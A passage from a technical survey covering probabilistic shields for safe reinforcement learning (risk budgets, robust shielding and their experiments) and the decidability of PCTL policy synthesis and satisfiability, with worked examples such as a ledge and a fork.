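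The same holds for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. Heck and colleagues add a first step to the example that settles the outcome with a fixed probability, chosen so that the agent meets the new limit exactly when its risk in the original example is at most 0.5. But when the limit is 0, a policy with any chance of reaching a bad state violates it whatever happens on other runs, so the classical shield can be both safe and maximally permissive.

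This proof doesn't involve algorithms. The limit would still hold for a shield with unlimited computing power, because it is a limit on a probability over all the runs the agent might have had, and the shield has information about only one of them.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield therefore has to fill in the missing runs somehow. Heck and colleagues define two shields that do this in opposite ways.

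The optimistic shield treats the agent as if it would take the safest actions on every run other than the current one. It keeps a tally of the extra risk the agent has taken so far:

$$\text{extra risk} = \sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(V(s_k, d_k) - V(s_k)\big).$$

Here $s_k$ is the state at step $k$, $d_k$ is the agent's choice there (a distribution over actions), $V(s_k,d_k)$ is the lowest possible risk after that choice, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$. The shield allows a choice as long as the tally stays at or below the limit minus $V$ of the initial state.

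In the ledge example with a limit of 0.05, the allowance is also 0.05. Going to the ledge uses 1/51, or 0.0196, of it. Running straight away would add 0.0804 and bring the total to 0.1, so the shield blocks it. The tally gives 0.059 for running after one crawl and 0.039 after two, matching the earlier direct calculation, so the shield allows the agent to run only from its third turn on the ledge. The tally is right here because all the agent's decisions lie along a single line of histories. The optimistic shield fails in the fork example because the risky actions on the left and right each use exactly the whole allowance of 0.5, so it allows both.

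The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would take the most dangerous actions on all other runs. It tracks how far the agent's choices have reduced the risk below the worst possible level, and allows risky actions only once this reduction is large enough. In the ledge example, the worst possible risk is 0.1, so the agent needs a reduction of 0.05. An agent that always takes the ledge achieves no reduction at the start, because the worst policy takes the ledge too. The shield therefore sends it on the detour, even if it was going to crawl the whole way. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin to choose between the detour and the ledge, it achieves the 0.05 reduction immediately and may take any action from then on.

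The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it guarantees only that the agent's choices so far are consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield guarantees the limit, and it interferes only when the agent's choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. Both take little computation because each needs only a running tally.

### Saturated shields

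Shields between these two can be safe but less strict than the pessimistic one. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe.

The fork example has infinitely many such shields. For any number $p$ between 0 and 1, a shield can allow the risky action with probability up to $p$ on the left and up to $1-p$ on the right. The total risk is then at most $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$. None of these shields is better than the others in general, since each choice of $p$ rules out different safe policies.

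Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit. For MDPs with cycles, the proof relies on Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, and doesn't give a way to build the shield. Their overview of the shields says "no algorithm" beside the saturated kind, but this is not an undecidability result, because the proof doesn't rule out an algorithm. For MDPs without cycles, they sketch a method that makes a separate state for each of the finitely many histories and passes the result to a linear programming solver.

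Their other results even suggest that saturated shields are computable in general. They build a shield step by step from a list of pairs, each containing a history and a choice the agent might make after it. The algorithm adds a pair if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit, and skips it otherwise. Each check is a finite calculation. No later step reverses a decision, because an unsafe shield stays unsafe when it allows more choices.

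If all the probabilities are rational, including those with which the agent chooses, an algorithm can list every possible entry in a fixed order. To find out whether the shield allows the millionth entry, it processes the first million. Heck and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and the procedure would be impractical, since even a fairly short history could come extremely late in the list. But it seems to establish that the obstacle is practical.

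The practical version uses only histories that the agent has produced. An offline shield is built from a log of past behaviour. An online shield starts as strict as the classical one and can become more permissive after each episode, so it blocks a new choice the first time but may allow it from the next episode on.

Updating the online shield at every step instead would be unsafe. In the fork example, the shield would permit the risky action on whichever side the agent chose. Each version of the shield is safe on its own, but the agent would reach the bad state every time.

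### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with 15 states, a power-management problem with 797 states, and two drone-delivery tasks with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. Of the three agents, the greedy one ignored safety, the timid one had learned to prefer safe choices, and the third acted at random. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the risk with the shield in place and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield uses the difference between an action's risk and the lowest possible risk, rather than their ratio. The memoryless shield is an offline shield that uses only the current state.

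| Model, agent | Limit | Risk without shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% | 0; 2% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% | 0.050; 85% | 0.044; 84% |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% | 0.054; 24% |
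| Large drone task, greedy | 0.05 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0; 16% | 0.050; 25% | 0.050; 26% | 0; 16% |
| Small drone task, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0; 72% | 0; 72% | 0.027; 81% |

The additive δ-shield often had no useful setting between blocking as much as the classical shield and blocking nothing. The original δ-shield, which compares ratios, never allowed a risky choice in these models because each model has a policy with no risk. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one. The optimistic shield allowed nearly everything in many cases. With the random agent on the large drone task and a limit of 0.01, the risk was still about 0.79.

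The online and offline shields did best overall, and the online one did nearly as well as the offline one without any data collected beforehand. The clearest exception is the random agent on the small drone task, where a memoryless shield did better, probably because it can reuse a decision whenever the agent returns to the same state. A random agent seldom repeats a long history, so what a shield learns from the history of one episode rarely applies to the next.

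The shields needed modest computing resources. The slowest handled about 700 decisions per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. In most cases the offline shield was close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data. Longer episodes slow the online shield. On the small drone task, it handled 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes but only 300 with 200-step episodes.

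### Carrying a risk budget

The agent can instead tell the shield how it plans to divide up the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall presented such a shield at AAAI 2025 for MDPs with known probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to uncertain probabilities and proves that the shield admits all safe policies and no unsafe ones. This appears to contradict the impossibility theorem.

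With known probabilities, the shield works as follows. It adds to each state a number $y$, the risk budget, which starts at the limit. At each step the agent chooses an action and also a new budget $v(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if no budget is below the lowest possible risk, so $v(s') \ge V(s')$, and if the budgets average out to no more than the current one:

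$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \le y.$$

If the agent randomises, the average also runs over its possible choices.

In the ledge example with a limit of 0.05, the agent still has its full budget of 0.05 when it reaches the ledge. Running requires 0.1, so the agent has to crawl. Falling requires a budget of 1 and reaching the goal requires none, so the budget $b$ for still being on the ledge must satisfy $0.01 + 0.49b \le 0.05$, which limits $b$ to about 0.082. After a second crawl, the budget can be as high as about 0.146, which is enough to run. The budget grows because the agent reserves none of it for outcomes where it reaches the goal, which leaves more for the other outcomes.

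The probability of having reached a bad state can't exceed the limit. The budget is 1 in a bad state, so this probability is at most the average budget. The average budget never increases, so it stays at or below the limit.

The shield also always leaves the agent an acceptable choice, because the budget is never smaller than the risk of the safest action. It excludes no safe policy, because the agent can declare a budget for each next state equal to the risk its own policy would run from there.

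In the fork example, the agent has to declare budgets for left and right before chance decides between them, and the two can add up to at most 1. An agent that plans to be risky on only one side declares 1 for that side and 0 for the other. To be risky on both sides, it would have to declare 1 for each, which the shield rejects.

Both results can be true because the shields receive different information. The shields of Heck and colleagues receive the states, the actions and the probabilities with which the agent chose, but nothing about its plans for runs that didn't happen. The budget shield receives that information too, and it restricts the plans as well as the actions. "Admits" also has a slightly different meaning for each. For Heck and colleagues, a shield admits a policy if the policy passes through unchanged. The budget shield admits a policy if some policy in the enlarged model declares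 acceptable budgets and behaves in the same way.

If the designer fixes the budgets instead of letting the agent declare them, the impossibility theorem applies again. Budgets of $p$ on the left and $1-p$ on the right give exactly the saturated shields described above.

In the implementation in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent chooses how to mix two actions, but a rule sets the risk budgets by adding the same margin to the lowest possible risk of every next state. In the fork example, this rule would give each side a budget of 0.5. It would therefore exclude a policy that always takes the risk on the left and never on the right, even though that policy meets the limit. The theorem that the shield admits every safe policy holds for the shield as defined, with the agent free to choose the budgets, but not when this rule sets them.

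Asking the agent for budgets also has drawbacks. Unlike an ordinary post-shield, this shield needs a learner that can handle a continuous budget and a larger set of actions. Early in training, the agent also predicts poorly how much risk will be useful later. A poor budget choice doesn't affect the guarantee, but it can leave the agent with too little budget in situations where taking a risk would have increased its reward.

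### When nobody knows the probabilities

So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known. If they are estimated from data, a shield built on the estimates can be wrong even if every calculation is correct.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* simulates each action in each state many times and uses a standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to calculate a range for each transition probability. The shield then uses the worst probabilities within those ranges, so the true risk is within the limit if every range contains the true value. The chance that at least one range is wrong is no more than the sum of each range's chance of being wrong, so the designer can choose ranges wide enough for an overall confidence of, say, 95%.

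Suppose an agent crawls on the ledge 1,000 times in a simulator, which records 10 falls, 490 cases where the agent stays on the ledge and 500 arrivals at the goal. Using a separate 95% confidence interval for each probability, the probability of falling could be as high as 0.018 and that of reaching the goal as low as 0.469. In the worst case, an agent that keeps crawling then falls with probability 0.018/(0.018 + 0.469), or about 0.037, nearly twice the true 0.0196. With a limit of 0.05, the shield can still allow the ledge, but with a limit of 0.03 it would have to require the detour until there was more data.

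Sampling cannot prove that a transition is impossible. After a thousand crawls without a fall, the upper bound on the probability of falling would still be about 0.004. The method therefore needs one more assumption, either that the designer knows which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability.

The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities earned good rewards but often broke the limit with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shields kept to the limit throughout. They earned less at first, but their rewards approached those of the shield with known probabilities as the data grew. With very little data, as in the version of Pac-Man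 where the agent sometimes slips, the probability ranges were so wide that no shield could guarantee the limit.

Each safety score came from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the measurements are a rough check. The proof is much better evidence that the robust shield is safe.

All this requires a simulator where the agent can try dangerous actions without harm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The agent learns in the environment itself, starting each episode from the initial state, and the shield has to protect it while it collects data. The method assumes that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. It uses observations to update its probability estimates and recomputes the shield from time to time.

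A shield can use different kinds of probability estimates. The simplest is a single number for each probability, smoothed so that an outcome nobody has observed yet doesn't count as impossible. After ten crawls without a fall, for example, the plain frequency of falling is 0, but a mild version of the smoothing gives 1/13. Other estimates are intervals. If an action's risk is estimated to be between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% and allows it.

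Both readings cause problems at the start of training. A robust shield may block the actions whose risk the agent needs to measure, which keeps the intervals wide and the shield strict. An optimistic shield lets the agent explore, but some of what it explores will be dangerous. The other method avoids this dilemma because it uses a simulator.

The shield of Brorholt and colleagues also gives a weaker guarantee than a risk budget, even with perfect estimates. It allows an action if the agent would still have a high enough probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. If no action qualifies, it allows those nearly as safe as the safest one. To keep the computation tractable, it ignores the risk the agent has already taken. In the three-stage task with a limit of 0.2 and a long enough horizon, being hasty has a risk of 0.19 at either stage. The shield would therefore allow it both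 times, and the total risk would again be 0.271.

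## PCTL: checking a formula is decidable, finding a policy is not

A limit such as "fall with probability at most 0.05" constrains the agent's total risk, measured from the start of a run. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), introduced by Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson, can also constrain the risk at every later point of the run. Checking whether a given finite-memory policy satisfies a PCTL formula takes little computation, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether any policy satisfies it.

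### Syntax and meaning

PCTL has state formulas Φ, which are true or false in a state of a Markov chain, and path formulas φ, which are true or false of a run:

$$\Phi ::= a \mid \neg\Phi \mid \Phi \wedge \Phi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\bowtie q}[\varphi] \qquad\qquad \varphi ::= X\,\Phi \mid \Phi\,U\,\Phi \mid \Phi\,U^{\le k}\,\Phi$$

Here $a$ is a proposition, $\bowtie$ is a comparison such as ≥, < or =, $q$ is a rational number between 0 and 1, and $k$ is a number of steps. "Next" and "until" mean the same as in LTL, and $U^{\le k}$ adds a deadline of $k$ steps. "Or", "implies", F and G are abbreviations. A state satisfies $\mathbb{P}_{\ge q}[\varphi]$ if a run from that state satisfies φ with probability at least $q$.

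Since $\mathbb{P}_{\ge q}[\varphi]$ is itself a state formula, it can appear inside another one. For the ledge example, a designer might write

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}\big[G(\text{ledge} \rightarrow \mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.95}[F\,\text{goal}])\big].$$

In words: with probability 1, whenever the agent is on the ledge, its chance of reaching the goal from there is at least 95%.

This is stricter than requiring $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 0.95}[F\,\text{goal}]$ only at the start. An agent that goes to the ledge, crawls twice and then runs satisfies the simple formula, because it reaches the goal with probability 0.961. But if it is still on the ledge after one crawl, its probability of reaching the goal falls to 0.941, and after two crawls to 0.9, so it violates the nested formula. The nested formula rules out dangerous plans that the simple formula accepts because the agent will probably never have to carry them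 out.

### Checking a formula

The model-checking algorithm works from the innermost subformulas outwards, labelling each state with the subformulas that are true there. When it reaches a probability operator, the states are already labelled with the subformulas inside, so it can treat those subformulas as ordinary propositions, compute one probability per state and compare each with the threshold.

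For an agent that takes the ledge and always crawls, the nested formula above gives these labels:

| Subformula | start | ledge | goal | fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chance of reaching the goal | 0.980 | 0.980 | 1 | 0 |
| that chance is at least 0.95 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| if on the ledge, that chance is at least 0.95 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| the whole formula | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The only real calculation is for the ledge, where the probability $x$ of reaching the goal satisfies $x = 0.5 + 0.49x$. In general, an "until" without a deadline requires solving a system of linear equations, and one with a deadline of $k$ steps requires about $k$ matrix-vector multiplications. Bordais and Busatto-Gaston summarise the running time for a Markov chain as polynomial in the size of the chain and proportional to the length of the formula and its longest deadline.

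In an MDP, the probability of a path formula depends on the policy, so the algorithm computes the lowest or highest probability over all policies, again by linear programming. The running time remains polynomial in the size of the model. The formula $\mathbb{P}_{\ge q}[\varphi]$ is usually read as requiring every policy to give $\varphi$ a probability of at least $q$, but it can also be read as requiring this of at least one policy.

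### One policy for the whole formula

Neither reading settles whether a single policy satisfies the formula. Consider the start state and the formula

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}[X\,\text{ledge}] \wedge \mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}[X\,\text{goal}],$$

which means that the next state is surely the ledge and also surely the goal. Some policy achieves the first half (take the ledge) and some policy achieves the second (take the detour). If "some policy" is the reading, the algorithm labels the start with both halves and hence with the whole formula. Yet no policy satisfies it, with or without randomisation.

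The "every policy" reading can go wrong in the other direction. Every policy either surely goes to the ledge next or doesn't, so every policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}[X\,\text{ledge}] \vee \mathbb{P}_{< 1}[X\,\text{ledge}].$$

But the detour violates the formula's left half and the ledge violates its right half. Neither half holds under every policy, so the algorithm rejects the formula.

Model checking still gives a designer two tests. An algorithm can rewrite any PCTL formula so that negation applies only to propositions and every threshold is a lower bound. If the rewritten formula passes under the "every policy" reading, every policy satisfies it, so no shield is necessary. If it fails under the "some policy" reading, no policy satisfies it, so no shield is possible. If it fails under the first reading but passes under the second, these tests don't determine whether a satisfying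 policy exists.

### How a policy can store a number

*Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2006) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every MDP and PCTL formula, whether some policy satisfies the formula. The paper calls an MDP a "1½-player game" because one player makes choices and chance counts as half a player. The proof uses a policy to encode a computer program's entire execution, including the values of its variables.

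The conference version of Brázdil and colleagues illustrates the main trick with a small game. A slightly simpler model works the same way:

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| begin | (no choice) | first 0.5, second 0.5 |
| first | again | first 0.5, blank 0.5 |
| first | stop | mark, with certainty |
| second | again | second 0.5, mark 0.5 |
| second | stop | blank, with certainty |

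The states "mark" and "blank" are final. Suppose the policy is to choose "again" $I$ times in "first" before choosing "stop", and $J$ times in "second". Each "again" halves the probability that the run is still going, so

$$\Pr(F\,\text{mark}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 2^{-I} + \tfrac12\,(1 - 2^{-J}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(2^{-I} - 2^{-J}).$$

For finite $I$ and $J$, this probability equals 1/2 exactly when $I = J$. For example, it is 1/2 when $I = J = 2$ and 9/16 when $I = 2$ and $J = 3$. The formula $\mathbb{P}_{=1/2}[F\,\text{mark}]$ therefore tests whether two numbers are equal, however large they are.

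We can test for other relations by adding a coin toss to the model. If the toss comes before "first" and sends half the runs to "blank", the probability is 1/2 exactly when $J = I + 1$. If it comes before "second" and sends half the runs to "mark", the probability is 1/2 exactly when $J = I - 1$.

The numbers are properties of the policy and may never appear in a run. A policy may prescribe choosing "again" twenty times, but half of the runs that reach "first" end after a single "again". Finding the number twenty requires the probabilities over all runs.

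### From numbers to a program

The program in the proof has two counters, like the one Chodil and Kučera later used. Both counters start at zero, and each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one unless the counter is zero, or offers a free choice of the next instruction. As in their work, the problem is whether the program can return to its first instruction infinitely often.

The MDP contains a block of states for each instruction. Each block has a coin toss for each counter. One outcome sends the run into a side branch, where the policy writes the value of that counter by repeated choices. The other sends the run on toward the block for the next instruction. When the program allows more than one next instruction, the policy picks one. Together, the runs under one policy encode an infinite sequence of instructions and counter values.

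The formula then has to guarantee that this sequence is a correct execution. It has four parts, joined by "and":

| Part | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | with probability 1, whenever the policy is writing a number, it has a positive chance of stopping | every number is finite |
| Succ | with probability 1, the chance of reaching the marked states is exactly 5/8 at each comparison | each step follows correctly from the one before |
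| Rec | with probability 1, every block has a positive chance of leading back to the first instruction | the first instruction recurs forever |
| NoRnd | with probability 1, at every choice, one next state is certain | the policy never randomises |

Succ compares each counter's value in one block with its value in the next. Let $V$ be the old value and $U$ the new one. For a counter that should stay the same, the probability of reaching a marked state is

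$$\tfrac58 + 2^{-(V+6)} - 2^{-(U+6)},$$

which is 5/8 exactly when $U = V$. For a counter that should grow by one, the last exponent is $U+5$, so the probability is 5/8 exactly when $U = V + 1$. Of the 5/8, a share of 1/2 comes from the comparison. The other 1/8 is the probability that the run passes through both blocks without entering a side branch for the counter. The formula counts those runs as having reached a marked state, so that later blocks don't affect the result.

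The test for zero uses the same comparison. If the policy marks a counter as zero, the MDP forces it to write zero in the next block, and the formula requires the old and new values to be equal. Marking a nonzero counter as zero therefore violates the formula.

Some policy satisfies the whole formula if and only if the program has an execution of the required kind. An algorithm for PCTL synthesis would therefore solve a highly undecidable problem.

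### Memory, nesting and exact thresholds

The proof depends on the policy having memory. In the state "first", a deterministic memoryless policy can only stop at once or never stop, so it can write only 0 or infinity. To write 20, a policy has to count how often it has chosen "again". Recording a whole execution can take unlimited memory, because the counters may keep growing.

The problem is easier but still undecidable when policies may use only finite memory, with no fixed limit on its size. For this case, Brázdil and colleagues replace Rec with the requirement that the program has a positive chance of reaching its halting instruction, which gives an ordinary halting problem. A program that halts takes finitely many steps, so a finite memory can hold its execution, but nobody can compute in advance how large that memory must be.

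Unlike the general problem, deciding whether a finite-memory policy satisfies the formula is semi-decidable. A designer could run the algorithm from *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* with a memory of size one, then two, and so on. This search eventually finds a satisfying finite-memory policy if one exists, and otherwise runs forever.

It can also run forever when a policy does exist. Brázdil and colleagues give an example with the formula

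$$\mathbb{P}_{>0}\big[G(\neg\text{stop} \wedge \mathbb{P}_{>0}[F\,\text{stop}])\big],$$

which means that there is a positive chance that the system never stops even though it could always still stop later. In their MDP, a policy satisfies this by keeping a tally that goes up with probability 3/4 and down with probability 1/4. The system stops only if the tally falls below its starting level, which happens with probability 1/3. No finite memory can hold such a tally. With finite memory, a run from which stopping always remains possible has at least some fixed chance of stopping within every stretch of a certain length, so it stops with probability 1.

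The proof has to compare counter values at every step of an infinite execution. An unnested $\mathbb{P}_{=5/8}[F\,\text{marked}]$ would compare them only once, from the initial state, so the proof nests it inside "with probability 1, always" to repeat the comparison at each step.

The threshold has to be exact, but Brázdil and colleagues point out that it could be any number strictly between 0 and 1. They chose 5/8 so that all transition probabilities could be 1/2. If the only thresholds are 0 and 1, the policy can no longer record counters in this way, and synthesis is decidable for some such fragments.

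Someone building a shield probably doesn't need such exact thresholds. In the small model above, raising $J$ from 20 to 21 while $I$ stays at 20 changes the probability of reaching "mark" by about 0.00000024. A designer who limits the risk of a fall to 0.05 doesn't care about differences that small, and the transition probabilities are rarely known that precisely anyway. This is a reason to doubt that practical specifications resemble the ones in the proof, but the general problem is still undecidable.

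### Why one table lists the problem as unknown

Recent papers disagree about what the 2006 theorem covers. Bordais and Busatto-Gaston cite it as showing that PCTL synthesis with history-dependent policies is highly undecidable. Ohlmann and colleagues also call the problem undecidable in their introduction, but their table of known results lists its complexity as "Unknown". They explain that the existing proofs concern logics slightly more expressive than PCTL, which allow either comparisons between probabilities or deadlines on "until".

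The proof by Bordais and Busatto-Gaston stores both counters in one randomised choice. If the counters hold $x$ and $y$, the policy takes a certain action with probability $\tfrac56 \cdot 2^{-x} \cdot 3^{-y}$. The formulas must then require, for example, that one probability be six times another, which PCTL cannot express directly.

The 2006 proof needs neither feature. Its formula uses only propositions, negated propositions, "and", "or" and four operators, all of which can be written in the PCTL grammar given by Ohlmann and colleagues. That grammar has lower bounds on probabilities, negation, "until" and "weak until" (Φ W Ψ, which is also true if Φ holds forever and Ψ never does).

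| Operator in the 2006 proof | Equivalent formula in the 2025 grammar |
|---|---|
| Φ eventually holds with probability 1 | $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}[\text{true}\;U\;\Phi]$ |
| Φ always holds with probability 1 | $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}[\Phi\;W\;\text{false}]$ |
| Φ eventually holds with positive probability | $\neg\,\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}[\neg\Phi\;W\;\text{false}]$ |
| Φ eventually holds with probability exactly 5/8 | $\mathbb{P}_{\ge 5/8}[\text{true}\;U\;\Phi] \wedge \mathbb{P}_{\ge 3/8}[\neg\Phi\;W\;\text{false}]$ |

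So the entry for full PCTL should read "highly undecidable".

The theorem covers both deterministic and randomised history-dependent policies, since NoRnd rules out any policy that randomises. For deterministic policies, Brázdil and colleagues show that synthesis is exactly as hard as the hardest problems of the form "is there an infinite sequence with a given arithmetical property?" (the class $\Sigma^1_1$). For randomised policies, their proof shows only that synthesis is at least that hard, which is enough to rule out an algorithm in both cases. Bordais and Busatto-Gaston state the results in the same way. The upper bound probably holds for randomised policies too, because an infinite sequence can also encode the digits of a policy's probabilities.

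### Does the proof extend to safety formulas?

Ohlmann and colleagues also list synthesis as unknown for safe PCTL, the fragment that allows negation only on propositions and has "next" and "weak until" but not "until". This entry is more defensible because the 2006 theorem doesn't apply directly. Fin and Rec require that something remain possible, and safe PCTL cannot express "with positive probability, eventually".

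The proof can probably be adapted, though. In the small model above, every run ends in "mark" or "blank" with probability 1. Consider the safety formula

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1/2}[G\,\neg\text{mark}] \wedge \mathbb{P}_{\ge 1/2}[G\,\neg\text{blank}].$$

It requires the probability of each ending to be at most 1/2. The two probabilities add up to 1, so both must be exactly 1/2. Two ordinary safety limits that leave no slack can therefore have the same effect as an exact threshold.

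The other parts of the formula seem manageable too. Safe PCTL can express NoRnd using "next" and "or". Fin is unnecessary because the counters start at zero and each comparison forces the next value to be finite as well. We can replace Rec with the requirement that the program never reach its halting instruction, which is a safety property. A policy would then exist exactly when the program runs forever, which no algorithm can decide.

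If this sketch is correct, synthesis is also undecidable for safe PCTL, though not necessarily highly undecidable. Neither paper states this conclusion. The sketch relies on "or" and "next", which are both missing from CPCTL, the smaller fragment for which Ohlmann and colleagues give an algorithm.

### Formulas without a given model

A PCTL formula is satisfiable if it is true in some state of some Markov chain, and valid if it is true in every state of every Markov chain. A 2025 theorem of Chodil and Kučera shows that satisfiability is highly undecidable, even for formulas whose only temporal operators are F and G. The theorem settled a question that had been open for about 30 years. Since a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, no algorithm can decide validity either.

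Satisfiability differs from synthesis because no MDP is given. No policy in the ledge example can visit the ledge with probability at least 0.5 and fall with probability at most 0.005, but the formula that requires both is satisfiable, because a model with a safer ledge would satisfy it. A designer therefore can't infer from satisfiability alone that a shield exists for a given MDP.

The 2025 theorem does matter for checking the specification itself. A specification is mistaken if it is unsatisfiable, meaning no environment could meet it, or valid, meaning it imposes no restriction. The theorem implies that no tool can detect every such mistake in PCTL.

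The proof is also harder without an MDP. Brázdil and colleagues could design a model in which a policy has to represent numbers by repeated halving. Chodil and Kučera had to force a suitable structure using the formula alone, which is difficult because different states can produce the same average. Suppose a state represents a number by giving some event a probability of 1/4. Replacing it with two equally likely states, where the event has probabilities 0 and 1/2, leaves the average at 1/4 when calculated from earlier states, but neither new state represents the original number.

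Chodil and Kučera solve this by representing each number with a pair of probabilities, which is a point in the plane. If $(v_1, v_2)$ represents $n$, then $n+1$ is

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{1 - v_1},\; \frac{\lambda\, v_2}{1 - v_1}\right)$$

for a fixed λ below 1/4. With a suitable starting point for zero, these points are the corners of a convex region. A corner is never the average of other points in the region, and further conditions in the formula keep all the relevant states inside it. Any states that replace the original one must then represent the same number. A single probability would not be enough, because the convex regions on a line are intervals, which have at most two corners.

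Chodil and Kučera (2024) show in *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* that the problem remains undecidable when restricted to finite Markov chains. For any fixed number of states, an algorithm can decide whether some chain of that size satisfies the formula, so trying one state, then two, and so on will find a finite chain if there is one. But there is no computable limit on how many states the search must try. Chodil and Kučera construct a formula in which changing two numerical thresholds can make the smallest finite chain that satisfies it as large as desired.

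Satisfiability becomes a special case of synthesis if the designer limits the probabilities to fractions with denominators up to $N$. Bordais and Busatto-Gaston explain how to build an MDP whose states are all the combinations of propositions and whose actions are all the allowed distributions over those states. The deterministic policies of this MDP produce exactly the allowed Markov chains.

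## Restrictions on PCTL that make a policy computable

The proof that PCTL synthesis is undecidable relies on policies with unlimited memory and on exact probabilities that the formula imposes at every step. Removing either one can make the problem decidable.

A small model helps to compare the options. An agent is waiting for a job to finish. At each step it chooses "fast", which finishes the job with probability 1/2, or "slow", which finishes it with probability 1/4. The rule is

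$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1}\big[G(\text{done} \vee \mathbb{P}_{=5/8}[F^{\le 2}\,\text{done}])\big],$$

which means that for as long as the agent is waiting, the probability of finishing within the next two steps is exactly 5/8. Nobody would write this rule for a real system, but it shows how much depends on the kind of policy the designer allows. It simplifies an example by Bordais and Busatto-Gaston.

### Restricting the policy

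A deterministic memoryless policy picks one action per state, so an MDP has only finitely many of them. Kučera and Stražovský point out in *Controller Synthesis for Finite-State Markov Decision Processes* that an algorithm can try them all and model-check the resulting Markov chains. Deciding whether any of these policies satisfies the specification is NP-complete. Checking one policy takes polynomial time, but there may be exponentially many, and no known method always avoids an exponential search. The waiting example has only two such policies. Always choosing "fast" finishes the job within two steps with probability 3/4, and always choosing "slow" does so with probability 7/16, so neither satisfies the rule.

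There are infinitely many memoryless policies if they may randomise, so Kučera and Stražovský treat the action probabilities as unknown real numbers. They translate "some policy satisfies the formula" into a statement that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons and quantifiers over the real numbers. Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every such statement.

In the waiting example, let $x$ be the probability of choosing "fast". The job stays unfinished for one step with probability $(3-x)/4$, so the rule requires $((3-x)/4)^2 = 3/8$. The solution is $x = 3 - \sqrt6$, or about 0.551.

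That number is irrational, and Brázdil and colleagues use formulas with irrational solutions to show why the problem is hard. A fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to decide whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number, a problem whose exact complexity is a long-standing open question. Brázdil and colleagues cite PSPACE as the upper bound, but Bordais and Busatto-Gaston find that the original work proves only EXPTIME (exponential time), and they see no convincing argument for PSPACE.

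A designer can also allow a fixed amount of memory. The method in *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* starts from a finite set of memory modes and a rule for updating them, such as "remember the last ten states", and computes only the action probabilities. On the ledge, three modes are enough to distinguish the first, second and later turns, so the policy can crawl twice and then run.

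The algorithm unfolds the formula from the initial state. It replaces "φ until ψ" with "ψ now, or φ now and 'φ until ψ' from the next step", moves on to the possible next states, and stops when it detects a loop. As it goes, it guesses which actions have probability 0 and which thresholds hold, and collects the equations and inequalities under which those guesses are correct. Any solution to them gives a policy. The method also covers formulas outside PCTL. One example requires that, with probability at least 0.8, every reading above 30° is followed by a probability of at least 0.5 that the temperature eventually stays below 24° forever.

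The paper proves that the method always stops and that it finds a policy with the given memory if there is one. The proof assumes a solver that can either solve each such system of equations or show that it has no solution. Ipopt, one of the solvers the paper suggests, searches numerically for a local solution, so a failed run wouldn't prove that no policy exists.

For PCTL, the method of Kučera and Stražovský extends in principle from memoryless policies to policies with bounded memory, because a policy with $k$ modes is a memoryless policy for a larger MDP whose states pair a mode with an original state.

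A policy found in any of these ways is safe under the original formula, because the restriction only narrows the set of policies the algorithm searches. The policy also produces a finite Markov chain, so a model checker can verify the result independently.

If a search fails, a policy with more memory may still satisfy the formula. In the waiting example, no deterministic memoryless policy works, but an agent with one bit of memory can alternate between "fast" and "slow". It then finishes within two steps with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8 if it starts with "fast", and 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8 if it starts with "slow". If the rule also requires the chance of finishing at the next step to be at least 1/2 or at most 1/4, which prevents randising, every memoryless policy fails but alternating still works. Even failed searches at every finite memory size would not rule out a satisfying policy,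 because some formulas, like the one that needed an unbounded tally, can be satisfied only with infinite memory.

A designer also cannot use these restrictions to show that a shield is unnecessary, because a learning agent with memory might break a rule that every memoryless policy satisfies.

### Thresholds of 0 and 1

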